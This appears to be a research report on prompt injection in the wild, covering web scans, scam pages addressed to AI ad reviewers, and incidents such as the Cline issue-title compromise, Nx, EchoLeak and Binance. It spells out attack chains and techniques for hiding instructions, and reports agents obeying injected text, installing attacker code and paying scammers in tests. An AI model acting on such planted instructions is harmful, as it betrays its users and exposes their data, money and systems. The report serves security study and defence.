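These results allow a rough estimate of how often agents obey injections that they come across by chance. Dividing 1.2 billion pages by 9,676 gives one affected page in about 124,000. Suppose a million agents each read 1,000 random pages a day and obey 1% of the injections they meet:

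1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 124,000 ≈ 8,000 affected pages a day

8,000 × 0.01 = 80 obeyed injections a day

If those 80 had the same mix of purposes as the full collection, about eight would promote a product, a person or a website. On average, fewer than one would instruct the agent to run a destructive command or hand over data, which the agent could do only if it had the necessary access. Most of the rest would spoil a summary, annoying the user but causing little harm.

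Real agents don't browse at random, though, so their exposure depends on which sites they visit. One template asking for a story appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, so an agent that never visited those hosts would never encounter it. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular domains, but job listings and shopping sites had higher rates even among fairly popular sites, so an agent searching for jobs would probably encounter more injections than one reading the news.

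The scan also missed some injections. It looked for known phrases, so it could miss unusual wording and other languages, and it covered few pages that require a login. A site could show the instruction only to AI agents and give Common Crawl a clean page. One page in 124,000 is therefore a lower bound for the pages scanned.

This estimate doesn't cover targeted attacks. If a company's AI agent reads every email from customers, an attacker can email it an injection worded for the agent's job, so the rarity of injections on the web makes no difference. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of a browser agent, attacks worked 23.6% of the time without Anthropic's protections and 11.2% with them (Andrews, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, 2026). Even the lower figure is about ten times the rate in the estimate. Newer models may resist better, but attackers can also improve their wording.

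### Whether malicious attempts are growing

In April 2026 Google published a scan of several editions of Common Crawl. Google searched for common phrases, had its Gemini model judge each passage's purpose, and then had people check the results. The categories were similar to those in the study by Khodayari and colleagues: pranks, advice to AI systems about how to summarise a page, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small malicious group. One site tried to send AI agents to a page of text that never finishes loading.

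The number of cases in the malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise could be as small as from 25 cases to 33, which could easily be due to chance.

The malicious prompts were also crude. Security researchers published working methods in 2025 for stealing data through AI agents, but Google found no significant use of them. One prompt that looked like an attempt at data theft was a website author's experiment. Google thought commands to delete a visitor's files were unlikely to work. It expects attacks to grow in both number and sophistication, partly because automation is making them cheaper.

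Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are now developing tools for these attacks. If so, attackers may soon need less skill, but the existence of such tools doesn't show that anyone has used them successfully.

A newer scan looked at headers, the technical notes that a web server sends along with every page. Browsers don't display them, but an agent's software may pass them to the model. Andrews, who works for the AI security company Signals Corps, examined the headers of 217 million responses from the September 2026 edition of Common Crawl. Almost 8,000 sites sent a header written for AI systems, but nearly all of these headers just pointed to another file or service. Only 30 sites sent injections, and 22 of those were pranks.

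The company also examined 113,457 llms.txt files, which sites publish specifically for AI systems, and found injection attempts in two. Most text that addresses an AI system is therefore not an attack. For example, *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins with a request that AI agents not follow the malicious examples in it.

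Andrews also tested three Claude models on injected headers in October 2026. By default, none of them acted on the headers. When the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in seven of nine runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%, but the contrast suggests that a careless request from the user can undo much of a model's resistance. The model is also partly doing what the user asked in that case, so whether it made a mistake is debatable.

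### A scam page written for an AI reviewer

The most elaborate page in any of these reports advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and made-up customer comments. Unit 42 first reported it in December 2025. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI advertisement reviewer to approve it, including claims that a compliance team had already checked the content.

Only one of the 24 instructions had to reach the reviewer and work, and the author seems to have tried every available method. Some instructions were in text of size zero or far outside the visible area. Others were assembled by code only after the page had loaded, which could defeat a scanner that reads the page too early. Others were split into pieces, written with lookalike letters from other alphabets, or repeated in several languages. One was written to close the reviewer's data record and add a new entry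 with the result "approved".

In a heading, Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of AI advertisement review, but the text below reports no confirmed success against a working reviewer. The page is strong evidence of an attempt, because it had a clear commercial purpose and its instructions addressed a particular kind of system. Nobody has shown that any platform's reviewer read the page or approved it.

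Unit 42 counted 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing instructions across all its detections. The most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). The report gives no totals. Its shares come from the company's own monitoring, which may explain why they look more threatening than those from Common Crawl, where about 1% of injections were meant to trigger a destructive command.

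Unit 42 rates an instruction's severity by the action it specifies, so a comment instructing an AI agent to delete its database counts as "critical" even if no agent would obey it.

### Pages that ask agents for money

The security company Forcepoint published a similar collection in April 2026. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages and concludes that attackers are using the technique as a weapon. The report identifies no victim, and several of the pages look harmless. One contains instructions for AI systems to write a poem about corn, and another contains instructions to name the site's author and mention cows. A third contains a demand for a secret key, but also an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual word for the answer in a hacking puzzle.

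Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Sewani suggests that templates shared between sites point to organised tools, but people also copy jokes from each other. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition than Sewani did and saw no evidence of coordination.

One of the ten pages instructs AI agents to send $5,000 through a PayPal link. Unit 42 had listed the same page the month before. Another page Unit 42 listed, which instructs agents to buy running shoes, appeared again in a July report from the security company Zscaler. Adding up the cases in these reports would count some pages twice.

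Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* gives the best evidence of criminal intent. Its first case was a website posing as documentation for Python software. The operators filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a programming error would find it. Hidden text presented a $3 licence key as the fix. The site also asked for about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and produced a fake key once the money arrived.

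Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in a closed environment without real money. Two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini made the payment. That 15% rate is far above the 1% in the estimate for random browsing. The instruction suited the agent's task, since fixing a software problem can normally involve buying a licence. Requiring the user to approve every payment would have given them a chance to stop the fraud in all four cases.

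There is no evidence that a real agent paid. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than this site requested, so the payments may have come from earlier frauds. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the requested amount wouldn't prove that an agent had sent it.

Zscaler's second case was a copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The copy contained hidden text instructing AI systems to rank it as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the copy as official when they also had the real site for comparison. With less context, one model accepted the copy when it was shown beside other sources, and another accepted it when it was shown alone. An agent with a reliable list of official addresses would therefore have been much less likely to accept the copy.

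Zscaler described its test results as "measurable real-world impact". The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, reported that the two campaigns had caused financial losses. Zscaler's own report documents attempted attacks through websites and demonstration payments in a test, but no financial losses.

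### Academic papers and CVs

Some people hide instructions in documents that they expect an AI system to judge. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported hidden prompts in 17 preprints, which are research papers posted online before a journal or conference has accepted them. The papers came from researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries. Some of the prompts were instructions to give only a positive review. One author defended the practice as a check on lazy reviewers who let AI do their work.

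The wording casts doubt on that defence. An author who wants to catch a reviewer using AI can use the hidden line to request an unusual but harmless phrase, then look for it in the review. A request for praise leaves little trace and helps the author if it works. These prompts therefore look like attempts to influence the verdict, though it isn't known whether any reviewer's AI system followed them.

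Job applicants also use hidden prompts. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 prompts promoting a job candidate, on 23 hosts. One told the AI system to give the candidate ten out of ten in every category and take five points off everyone else. These counts are weak evidence of how common the practice is, because most applicants send their CVs directly to employers, where a scan of the public web can't find them. Unit 42 counts such prompts, found in CVs and papers, among the low-impact cases that came before the advertisement page.

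Some employers try to spot candidates who didn't write their own applications by adding an instruction to the job advertisement that tells AI systems to include the phrase "aligns perfectly". An honest applicant might use the same phrase by chance, so a rarer one would be fairer.

Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reports that text hidden in white on a white background has turned up in a US court filing. Website owners used the same trick 25 years ago to climb search rankings.

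## Confirmed break-ins through AI agents

An instruction hidden on a web page does nothing until an agent with access to something worth stealing reads it. Software companies have made things easier for attackers by connecting agents to the places where strangers submit bug reports. In the best-documented break-in through a tricked agent, in January 2026, an attacker used an agent connected in this way to target the keys a company uses to publish its software. Some larger incidents also involved AI agents, but in most of them the attacker got in by ordinary means, and it is doubtful whether a model made a mistake at all.

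### How a bug report opened Cline's release system

Cline is an open-source programming agent that its makers say has 5 million installs. Its code is on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025 the Cline team set up an AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude, to read and respond to each new issue. The agent could run commands on the temporary machine it worked on, and its prompt included the issue's title exactly as the user had typed it.

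The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains how one issue could lead to control of Cline's releases:

1. The attacker writes a title that looks like an error message and asks the agent to install a helper program before it continues.
2. Claude installs the program. A set-up script inside it starts immediately, so Claude has no chance to inspect what the script does.
3. The script can't publish anything from this machine. But the machine shares a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that builds Cline's nightly test version. The script floods the cache until GitHub deletes the genuine files, then puts altered ones in their place.
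4. The nightly job loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code. This job holds the publishing tokens, which work like passwords for the online stores that distribute Cline.
5. The tokens for the test version also work for the normal version, so the attacker can send an update to ordinary users.

The model makes its mistake in step 2. When Khan tried the attack on a copy of Cline's repository, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the attacker's instructions every time. The later steps use techniques that security researchers already knew, and Khan himself had published a free tool that automates swapping cached files. Another company, Aikido Security, had publicly described the same kind of unsafe set-up.

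Khan recommended that Cline stop the agent from running commands, stop using cached files in release jobs, and publish test versions under a separate identity. Each change would have stopped the attack at a different step, and none requires a model that is harder to fool.

### The attacker didn't wait for the disclosure

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and got no answer, despite several follow-up messages. He disclosed it publicly on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes, but eight days later somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline. An attacker appeared to have read Khan's article and acted on it.

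In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) found a different order of events by recovering a deleted issue from an archive of GitHub activity. The dates below are in UTC.

| Date | Event | Days since the private report |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent | −11 |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately | 0 |
| 2 January | Khan's test issues appear in a public copy of the repository | 1 |
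| 28 January | The attacker opens an issue in Cline's real repository | 27 |
| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the agent | 39 |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every publishing token | 41 |
| 17 February | Someone publishes the unauthorised version | 47 |

The attack came 12 days before public disclosure. Khan's report was still private, but he confirmed to Bargury that his test copy had been public. The title of the attacker's issue closely followed the wording in Khan's tests. The attacker closed the issue about five minutes after opening it and changed the title to "user error".

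Exploitation began 26 days after Khan's first visible test and 12 days before his article. The release on 17 February came eight days after the article, but the attacker had probably held the token for about two weeks by then.

The issue probably led to the theft of the token, but the evidence linking them is circumstantial. Between 31 January and 3 February, Khan noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly builds, of a kind that his own tool leaves behind. At first he wasn't certain that the intruder had come in through the AI agent. On 10 February he received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working publishing credentials for Cline, and he passed the warning on. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) describes the same route from issue title to publishing token. Together with the recovered issue, this makes a strong case, and no other explanation fits the dates as well.

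The final failure had nothing to do with AI. While replacing its tokens, Cline deleted the wrong one for npm, the store that distributes its command-line version. The team checked an npm page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the stolen one. Cline also reviewed every release since December and correctly assured Khan that all of them were its own, but the attacker hadn't used the stolen token yet, so the review gave no protection against it.

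### Four thousand downloads

The unauthorised version remained the current version for about eight hours. Its only change was an added command that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer, according to GitLab's copy of the official security notice, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source AI agent that people normally choose to install to carry out tasks for them.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity noticed the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline published a clean version at 19:23.

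StepSecurity put the number of downloads at about 4,000, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. This is close to what normal traffic would produce. An entry in the AI Incident Database gives Cline's usual rate as about 90,000 downloads a week, and a week has 168 hours:

90,000 × 8 ÷ 168 ≈ 4,300

The number of affected machines is unknown, though a few thousand at most seems likely. The download count may overstate it, because a company's build server may download the same package many times a day and some developers block installation commands. It may also understate it, because a company that keeps one copy for all its staff would count as a single download. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations at the time, so the command did run on some machines.

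The attack could have done much more harm. Khan had warned that an attacker could reach millions of developers through Cline's code editor extension, which many people let update automatically. Cline had replaced the tokens for the extension, so only the npm version was still open to attack. The intruder could also have installed a password stealer instead of OpenClaw.

Cline called the added software benign, and nobody has reported a theft. Bargury objected to the low severity rating in Cline's notice because an outsider had been able to run any program on Cline users' computers. Both are right, since the attack did little harm but gave the outsider almost complete access.

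It is less clear whether this was an attack in the wild. Bargury concludes with high confidence that the intruder was a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in return for rewards or recognition. A day earlier, the same account had attacked a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters, hiding a command in the name of a code branch so that an ordinary program would run it by mistake. A person with that background may have seen prompt injection as another way to get a command executed.

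The Cline case belongs in the count as a confirmed success without measured harm, because Cline hadn't invited anyone to steal its token and the people who got OpenClaw hadn't agreed to take part in a test. The intruder used a false name, deleted the evidence and kept a working token for weeks. In one of the MITRE exercises, by contrast, the researcher showed a warning to the 16 strangers who ran his or her add-on, then explained the experiment publicly. A stricter reader could apply CISA's exclusion of security research and call the Cline case a product demonstration, which would remove the clearest example from the record.

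### Nx and Amazon Q

In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. They had obtained the publishing token by a method very similar to the Cline attack. An automated job on GitHub pasted the title of a proposed code change into a command, so an attacker could run code by putting it in the title. No language model was involved. Ordinary programs have run data as instructions by mistake for decades, and developers have well-tested ways to prevent this that aren't yet available for language models.

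Once the altered Nx was on a developer's computer, it collected passwords and access keys. It also looked for three AI coding assistants (Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q), started any it found with their permission checks turned off, and prompted them to search for files worth stealing, such as cryptocurrency wallets. The malware then posted what it gathered to public pages under the victims' GitHub accounts. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 leaked credentials.

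That figure measures the harm from the whole theft, but ordinary code in the malware collected many of the credentials, and some of the assistants refused to help. Even an assistant that complied may not have been fooled in the sense that matters here. The request came from a program running under the developer's own account, so only its content could have suggested that it came from a stranger, and a developer might have an honest reason to look for old wallet files. Nx is best recorded as a confirmed theft in which AI assistants were used as tools, though how much they contributed to the loss is unknown.

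The destructive prompt planted in Amazon's coding assistant is a weaker case, because the break-in was ordinary and no model received the prompt. An automated build job at Amazon held a GitHub token with excessive permissions, which allowed the intruder to get the prompt into the official release of an extension with nearly a million installs. A syntax error stopped it from running in July 2025. The intruder told the news site 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security.

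If the code had worked, it would have started the agent and told it to delete files, as though the user had typed the command. Separating the user's instructions from outside text wouldn't have helped here or in the Nx attack. It might have helped in the Cline attack, because the instruction came in a stranger's bug report.

### Trading agents

In March 2025 an attacker took about 55 ether, then worth roughly $106,000, from a wallet belonging to AIXBT, an AI agent that posts about cryptocurrency on X. The agent's maintainer said that the attacker had broken into the dashboard for controlling it and queued requests for transfers there, which would mean the attacker didn't need to trick the agent. An agent that controls a cryptocurrency wallet still looks like an ideal target for such tricks, because a single obeyed instruction can move money that nobody can recall.

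In the Freysa game of November 2024, players paid to send messages to an AI agent that had been instructed not to release a prize fund. The 482nd message got the agent to release about $47,000 by misrepresenting its payment function as a way to receive money. The model clearly made a mistake and real money changed hands, but Freysa was a product demonstration with a prize, and the players were following its rules. The AIXBT case was a theft, but there is no evidence that the model was fooled.

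### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods, so someone compiling losses from attacks on AI could easily rank this theft first.

The Binance hack began in June, when an employee who worked on the exchange's wallets clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a doctored copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. The employee had been trying to install an AI coding tool, according to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026). The advertisement fooled a person and could have fooled someone looking for other software, although the headline blames "vibe coding", which means having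 an AI system write software from a description. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives the rest of the sequence from Binance's report:

- In September a supposed recruiter contacted a second engineer through a real job site. After two interviews, the engineer downloaded a test assignment onto a work computer. It contained malware that the security software didn't recognise.
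- On 20 October the attackers used an internal AI tool, through that engineer's computer, to take over the computers of the first employee and a third engineer.
- On the first employee's computer they found a token that allowed them to run new software on Binance's systems.
- On 29 October they used the token from the third engineer's computer to start a malicious program. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent them 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP.

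The transfers continued for nearly four hours, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Binance froze about $2.85 billion and said it would repay customers.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says the only new element was the victim's AI tool, not the attacker's. He says no model was required for the other steps, which were a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad.

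Segal's account of the theft is persuasive, but it doesn't settle whether the AI tool made a mistake. Binance hasn't explained how the attackers used the tool, and there are at least three possibilities. They could have planted text that it later read while working for the other two engineers. This would be prompt injection, the only one of the three that would clearly exploit an adversarial weakness. They could have used the second engineer's account to give the tool orders, if it had permission to run commands on colleagues' computers. Or they could have altered the tool's own software to deliver malware, as they might have done with any shared program.

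Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. That would make sense after any of the three, though the changes to access controls fit the second particularly well. The theft caused measured harm and an AI tool was one step in it, but there is no evidence so far that anyone fooled a model. The $6.3 billion is far larger than every other loss in the record, so it should stay out of the total unless Binance publishes more.

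### Serious flaws with no known victims

The best-known flaw of this kind is EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents. Aim Labs, a security research team, reported it to Microsoft in early 2025 and published it that June. The attacker only had to send an employee an email:

1. The email contains instructions for Copilot, written as though they were meant for the human recipient. This gets them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.
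2. Later the employee asks Copilot about something else. Copilot searches the mailbox for relevant material and retrieves the attacker's email along with confidential documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser tries to display the image. In doing so it sends the address, with the details in it, to the attacker by way of a Microsoft service that the browser trusts.

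The employee doesn't have to click anything or even open the email. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak therefore remains a demonstration on a real product, although it threatened far more sensitive data than the Cline attack did.

The way the two companies handled the reports largely explains the different outcomes. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could fix it for everyone before Aim Labs published, and criminals who read about EchoLeak in June could no longer exploit it. Cline's flaw stayed open for 39 days after the private report, and working examples were public for most of that time. Microsoft's assurance is limited, because an attacker who found the flaw independently would have left only an email and a request for an image as traces.

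Cline later had another serious flaw, described in GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package*. A task-board program used by Cline's command-line version accepted connections from any website the developer visited. The website could read the agent's messages and insert its own prompts, which could let an attacker run code on the developer's computer. The advisory doesn't report an actual attack. Such an attack would also be a poor test of the model, because the inserted prompts would arrive through the same channel as the developer's.

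### A rough exploitation rate

There is no complete list of flaws in AI agents, so any estimate of the share that attackers have exploited is partly guesswork, but two collections provide a starting point. On most days in August 2025, the researcher Johann Rehberger published a flaw in an AI agent or coding assistant. In December 2025 another researcher, Ari Marzouk, announced more than 30 flaws in AI programming tools. Both presented the flaws as research findings, not incidents. Adding EchoLeak and the two Cline flaws, and allowing for some overlap, gives a total of about 50.

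Only one of the 50, the flaw in Cline's issue agent, has a well-documented exploitation, a rate of 2%. If the 50 were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%. If the Cline intruder is counted as a researcher, the count drops to zero in 50, and the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 6%.

The 50 flaws aren't a random sample. The Cline flaw is on the list because someone exploited it, which raises the measured rate. The rate also leaves out thefts that nobody noticed, and a successful EchoLeak attack would have been easy to miss. Many more flaws have come to light during 2026, and attackers may have used some of them. A reasonable guess is that attackers exploit a few per cent of the flaws in agents. CISA's figure for ordinary software is similar, at less than 4%, so there is no good evidence that attackers exploit flaws in agents more or less often than other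 flaws.

The evidence on speed is even thinner, because one timed case can't show what is typical. Attackers have quickly exploited conventional flaws in agent software. In April 2025 researchers published details of a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI agents, that let anyone run code on its server without logging in or having to fool a model. CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 5 May, less than a month later.

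The Cline intruder was about as fast, attacking 26 days after Khan's first visible test. Khan had already done much of the work, since his test issues supplied the wording and his free tool could handle the cache. Underhill reports that criminals are building their own prompt-injection tools, so they may not need a researcher's example next time. Cline would have been safe from this intruder if it had acted on the private report within 26 days.

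## Why attackers mostly use simpler methods

The Cline intruder used a researcher's wording instead of inventing an attack. Spammers, phishers and identity fraudsters have mostly done something similar, using the easiest method that worked. Apruzzese and colleagues treat it as a general rule of security that real attackers choose the method that takes the fewest resources, while defenders deal with the most likely threats first. If they are right, much of the gap between the attacks in research papers and those recorded in deployed systems comes from attackers' choices.

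### The attacker's calculation

An attack is worth roughly this much to the person considering it:

value = p × G − c − q × L

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, and G is the gain if it does. c is the cost of preparing and carrying out the attack, including the value of the attacker's time. q is the chance of getting caught, and L is the resulting loss. A well-informed attacker uses the attack only if its value is above zero and higher than that of every alternative, including other crimes.

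Suppose an online grocer refunds £20 for spoiled fruit whenever an image model accepts the customer's photograph. A fraudster planning 100 claims could dab gravy on fresh peaches, which the model classifies as rotten 40% of the time. Or she could pay a specialist to compute a faint pattern that makes the model classify clean peaches as rotten 90% of the time. Either way, she has a 5% chance of getting caught, which would cost her £2,000.

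| | Gravy | Computed pattern | Computed pattern, cheaper to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected refunds from 100 claims | £800 | £1,800 | £1,800 |
| Cost of preparation | £50 | £1,500 | £200 |
| Expected loss from getting caught | £100 | £100 | £100 |
| Value to the fraudster | £650 | £200 | £1,500 |

The computed attack works more than twice as often as the gravy but earns less than a third as much. In the last column only the cost of preparation has changed, perhaps because someone released a free program, and the computed attack now earns far more. It earns more than the gravy whenever preparation costs less than £1,050.

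She also pays the specialist only once, so even at £1,500 the computed pattern would be the better choice above 145 claims, if the risk stayed the same. Large, organised groups therefore have the most reason to compute their attacks.

### Six explanations and how to tell them apart

People who have noticed the gap explain it in at least six ways. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What investigators should see if it is right |
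|---|---|
| Easier routes exist | Computed attacks appear after defenders block the crude ones |
| There is little profit | Attacks begin once the same kind of model controls money |
| Attackers can't reach the model | Attacks increase after a model leaks or its maker publishes it |
| Other layers stop the attack | More attacks succeed where the same model works alone |
| Attacks fail outside the lab | Failed attempts turn up |
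| Attacks happen unseen | Careful audits find attacks that nobody had reported |

Profit is most useful for explaining which systems attract attackers. Criminals can make money by getting past spam filters, advertisement review and identity checks, and all three have long records of exploitation. Altering road signs offers no such profit, and nobody is known to have copied the tape trick. Raff and colleagues likewise judged that a realistic attacker would gain little in half of their eight cases. But profit can't explain the choice of method. Phishers, for example, have plenty to gain from fooling a detector, yet they still blur logos by hand.

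The availability of easier methods better explains what attackers choose. Advertisers on Facebook hid their products more carefully as the company removed more of their posts, and altered pornographic advertisements were far more common on strictly policed Chinese platforms than on Twitter. In both cases, people put in more effort where simple methods had stopped working, but they didn't go as far as gradient-based attacks. The weakness of this explanation is that almost any choice looks like the easy one afterwards. A fair test would estimate how difficult each method is before finding out which one criminals used.

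Lack of access is an obstacle to attacking some systems. Outsiders can't normally query a network intrusion detector, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* adds that the measurements these detectors use are closely linked. An intruder who sends extra packets to change one measurement also changes the total traffic and perhaps the length of the connection. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* deals with attacks that transfer from one model to another, so an attacker may not need access to the target.

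Lack of access can't fully explain why attackers mostly use simpler methods. They could have computed gibberish strings on open models to use against chatbots, but the published misuse cases rely mainly on pretexts.

Additional layers of checking can make an attack unprofitable even when they catch only some attempts. If the grocer's staff review one claim in five, they will see clean peaches in the computationally altered photographs and refuse those refunds, which lowers the success rate from 90% to 72%. The attack then goes from earning £200 to losing £160. The gravy attack still earns £650 if the staff mistake gravy for rot as often as the model does. Changes too faint for people to notice are a disadvantage when the attacker also has to fool a person.

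The Cline break-in is consistent with this explanation, since the agent could run commands and strangers' text reached it unchecked. A proper test would compare companies that use the same model but different checks, and nobody seems to have published one.

Many computed attacks work badly outside the lab. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that this is especially true against detectors that keep changing, since an attack fitted to one version of a model may fail against the next. But if failure were the main reason for the gap between lab results and real exploitation, investigators should find failed attempts. They have found them for prompt injection, where thousands of pages carry instructions that most models ignore, but they haven't found stickers on road signs or patterned glasses at border gates. Either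 nobody tried these physical attacks, or the people who might have tried knew in advance that they wouldn't work.

The last explanation is the hardest to rule out. Apruzzese and colleagues end a talk on whether real attackers compute gradients with the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)". Researchers can make progress by planting known computed examples and measuring how many the investigators find, as the study of altered pornographic advertisements did. They can also look at what criminals sell, because a seller has to advertise even when the buyer's attack leaves no trace. Sellers have offered packed malware, modified phones and trusted accounts, but no comparable trade in computed patterns has come to light. That is fairly good evidence about ordinary crime but weak evidence about governments, which can develop methods privately and use them rarely.

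No single cause explains all the cases. Few if any attacks on driving systems have been recorded, mostly because they offer little profit. People who send spam, evade moderation or commit identity fraud use crude methods mostly because they are easier. Attackers do attempt prompt injection on the web, but most attempts fail.

### Gilmer and colleagues on unrealistic attackers

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues examined papers proposing defences against small changes. Many of these papers described such changes as a serious security danger. For each scenario used to motivate the papers, the researchers asked whether an attacker would choose a small computed change over other ways of reaching the same goal.

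Researchers have concluded that an attacker would usually choose a simpler method than an adversarial example. Stickers on a stop sign may not fool a particular car, whereas knocking the sign over always works. An intruder at a guarded entrance would prefer a good mask to patterned glasses, because the mask also fools the guard. A fraudster could alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger sum, but once a clerk saw that the picture didn't match that sum, the bank would reverse the payment sooner than it would for an ordinary forgery.

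"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. If the model's error rate is e and each try is independent, this takes 1/e tries on average. An attacker therefore needs about 50 tries against a model with a 2% error rate, but only 10 if a defence raises that rate to 10%. Many of the defences the paper reviews raised the error rate and so made this attack easier.

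Later work also showed that 18 of the defences were weaker than their papers had reported. This was partly because measuring the worst case exactly is computationally very hard, so researchers had tested the defences with a particular search for errors, and a better search then found more.

*An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a reader's essay on the paper, recommends preparing first for "an army of internet trolls" who try silly things to see what happens. It cites a test in which researchers shifted and rotated each picture at random ten times and kept the worst result. This alone cut the accuracy of image models by 26% to 72%, depending on the collection of pictures.

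Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of its argument. He thinks security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. A single gradient step finds an error in most undefended models, even though the inputs it produces are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. He would choose between models by estimating how often attackers will be present.

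That gives a usable rule. If a is the share of inputs that come from attackers, a robust model breaks even when:

a × (extra accuracy under attack) = (1 − a) × (accuracy lost on ordinary inputs)

A model that gains 38 percentage points of accuracy under attack and loses two otherwise is worth using once attackers supply 5% of inputs. In a comparison that the paper reprints, the threshold for one robust model was 7.1%, and another was never the best choice at any attack rate. Attackers supply well over 7% of a spam filter's inputs but far less of a sign reader's. But the rule counts all mistakes equally. If one successful attack could empty a company's accounts, the robust model would be justified at a much lower attack rate.

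### The case for studying worst cases anyway

One reply to this criticism is that the research was never only about criminals. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) points out that some of the early work on neural networks had a scientific aim, which was to explain how a model that handles new pictures so well can fail after a change nobody can see. The answer could show whether models learn meaningful patterns or accidental ones, which would be worth knowing even if there were no fraudsters.

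In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a set of slides for a talk, Carlini similarly writes "I don't care if a defense is robust", as long as people learn something new from it. But Carlini also thinks that the field has become very good at producing adversarial examples and should turn to real systems. Carlini judges attacks by whether they contain new ideas, target a real system and assume a realistic attacker. Attacks on ad blockers meet all three criteria. Website owners have an obvious reason to disguise their advertisements, because they lose money when software recognises them.

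Scientific value is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't show that a defence makes a product safer. Whether it does depends on whether solutions to the simplified problem also work against attackers who don't follow its rules. Goodfellow and others hoped such solutions would when they proposed small changes as a toy problem. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best defences seemed to work only against the kind of change they had been trained on. Five years later, Al-Maliki and colleagues wrote that a decade of massive effort still hadn't fulfilled the hope of scaling up to complete, realistic systems.

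Research on adversarial weaknesses has had unintended benefits. For example, people can add computed changes to their own photographs so that an image generator produces unrealistic results when a stranger tries to edit them. Studying worst cases also helps defenders prepare in case these attacks become easier, and whether that is happening is now the more urgent question.

### Is the gap closing?

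Google expects hidden instructions for AI agents to become more common and more sophisticated, for three reasons. Agents can do more, so an attacker gains more by hijacking one. They also carry out actions more reliably, so an agent that obeys a planted instruction is more likely to complete it. And attackers are using agents themselves, which reduces the cost of an attack. Google has measured a rise in malicious pages so far, but this is only weak evidence for its forecast.

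There is better evidence that the cost of skilled hacking has fallen. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network, whose designers had reviewed its security and hadn't planted a way in. The two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never compromised it.

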